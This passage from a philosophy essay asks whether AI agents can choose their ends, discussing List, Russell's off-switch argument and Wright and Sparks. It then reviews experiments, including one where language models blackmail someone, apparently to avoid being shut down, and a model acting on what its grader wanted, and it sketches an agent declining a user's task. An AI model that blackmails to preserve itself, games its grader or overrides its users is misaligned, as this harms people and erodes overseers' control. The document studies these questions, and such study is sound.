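Choosing an end also requires that one could have declined it. List gives three conditions for free will: the system acts on beliefs and desires, it can take different courses of action, and its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. He would test whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour. List treats success in explaining a system as evidence that it is an agent, whereas Dennett treated that success as what makes it one.

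List argues that a computer can have alternatives even though its exact state usually fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a coding agent has a failing test and enough time either to repair the program or to ask the user for help. That description leaves both steps open, even if a complete list of the numbers in the computer's memory would leave only one. On his view, the broader description is the relevant one for choice, in people as well as machines. He also thinks a choice can be predictable. His friends know that he will order a drink without alcohol, for example, because he always does.

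Dennett suggested that an agent can act freely without any alternative. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other. List thinks Luther did have an alternative but could not have taken it without abandoning his values. List seems right about the action, but choosing an end would also require that Luther could have reconsidered those values if given good reasons.

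List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers because one can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. He describes a chess computer as a rule that turns each position into another. He concedes in a footnote that if stating the rule requires mentioning the program's objective, the explanation may still involve choice. For a strong chess program, any rule that left out the objective would be enormously long, so his reason for excluding it is weaker than it looks. But even if a chess program met all three of his conditions for free will, it would be choosing only moves and would still have no way to decline to play for a win.

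### Learning people's ends and judging them

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should not have fixed objectives. Because designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, he would have machines try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it. This uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, but first letting her switch the robot off if the plan would be harmful is worth 6. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by letting her decide.

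Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think that Russell should have gone further. His machine revises its estimate of what people want but doesn't evaluate whether what they want is worth doing, though Russell recognises that it sometimes isn't. Wright and Sparks argue that a rational agent must also reason about what its ends should be and respond to good reasons for adopting them. They add that a machine that pursued pointless ends efficiently would not really be intelligent. This last claim is partly about the word "intelligent", and someone could accept everything else and still call the machine intelligent but foolish.

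Wright and Sparks mainly distinguish selecting by a fixed standard from revising that standard. Russell's machine can go from fetching coffee to fetching tea, or from obeying a request to questioning it, but only because it has learned more about what people want. The machine Wright and Sparks want could decide against something that everyone wanted. They don't claim that machines can have freedom in Kant's sense, and they expect that responding to reasons would also explain what kind of uncertainty a machine should have. Their proposal is less reassuring than Russell's, because a machine that doubts whether people want good things has some reason to consult them and some reason to ignore them. The machine also wouldn't be choosing its ends if its designers simply replaced "do what people want" with a fixed theory of what is good.

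### Whether stated reasons do the work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contains test questions that ask a language model whether it would accept a new goal. One announces a plan to replace the model's core goal with another that is equally helpful and equally dangerous, and asks the model to accept or object. The fullest version of the prompt also encourages the model to accept, gives five answered examples, and supplies the letter of the accepting answer, so the researchers have made the choice for the model. An answer the model produced unaided would still be weak evidence that it would accept a new goal, because choosing a letter doesn't replace its goal.

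More informative experiments remove a reason and test whether the decision changes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with a scenario in which language models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. They took four models that write out their reasoning and collected 20 examples from each that ended in blackmail. They deleted each sentence in turn, along with everything after it, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Because a model often reintroduces a deleted idea later, they also repeated the procedure until the idea no longer came back.

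Sentences in which a model declared that its survival came first were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on the outcome. The *divergence* between outcomes with and without them, which is zero when the two sets are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a shift from 50 to 54 per cent in a yes-or-no outcome has a divergence of about 0.003. Removing sentences that contained a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatened to expose an affair, had a larger effect.

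Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalisations than causes. This is convincing about the statements, but it doesn't show that survival played no part. The threat was still in the prompt, and a model could respond to it without saying so. Testing that would require removing the threat.

Their other results suggest that considerations written in a model's reasoning can affect what it does. They inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from elsewhere usually had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The effect was much larger when they drew several continuations from the model and kept one that expressed the doubt, and in some cases blackmail disappeared entirely. Since the text up to that point was the same, the new sentence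 must have made the difference, though perhaps through its wording as well as its meaning.

In a simpler setting, the grid world of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), editing a model's written reasoning also strongly redirected its preferences among actions. But changes in whether its stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes of mind, so when the model revised its choice, it usually wasn't because it had corrected a mistake about the grid.

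*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) compares the reasons that models give with the changes that alter their decisions. When a model's rationale appealed to expected value, changing the case altered its decision in the predicted direction between 59 per cent of the time, for o3, and 88 per cent, for Opus 4.8. This agreement is fair, but nearly every rationale at that stage appealed to expected value, so the label did little to distinguish one decision from another. The researchers classed some rationales at a later stage as rationalisation. When they made a targeted change in those cases, all four models always switched to halting the deployment, although each model had only 13 to 44 such cases. Some other changes substantially affected decisions but did not appear in the models' explanations.

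These experiments show that models can drop a plan, sometimes because of a consideration they have written down. The experiments concern what to do in a particular case, and none shows a model revising the standard it uses to decide. The late version of o3 likewise changed its behaviour while still acting on what it thought its grader wanted.

### What would count as electing an end

Suppose researchers give an agent several weeks to catalogue the fish in a lake, which it can do only by netting them. They vary what the agent finds out about the netting and whether the user still wants the catalogue. No reward or instruction favours stopping.

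| What the agent finds out | An agent fixed on the catalogue | An agent fixed on pleasing the user | An agent that judges whether the catalogue is worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting is harmless and the user wants the catalogue | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| Netting is harmless and the user has lost interest | Goes on | Stops | Asks whether anyone else could use it |
| Netting kills most of the fish and the user wants the catalogue | Goes on | Goes on | Objects or stops |
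| Netting kills most of the fish and the user has lost interest | Goes on | Stops | Stops |

An agent that behaved as in the last column would have kept the end in some circumstances and declined it in others, for reasons that bear on whether the end is worth pursuing. Researchers could then remove statements about the fish dying from its reasoning, as Macar and colleagues removed statements about survival, and see whether it went back to netting. They could also reword the reports without changing the facts, which should not change the agent's behavior.

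The agent might still be following a fixed rule against killing animals that it learned in training. To find out, the researchers could give it a reason to doubt the rule in this case, for instance by telling it that most of the fish in the nets belong to an invasive species that is wiping out the others. If the agent weighed that reason, they could then question its concern for native species. They could not test every standard, but nobody could do that for the cellist either. The result would count as electing an end if good reasons could change each standard they questioned, and if whatever the agent decided then guided its work in other lakes without a prompt. If the agent refused to net fish whatever it learned about them, that would be evidence of a fixed rule, however good its argument for refusing.
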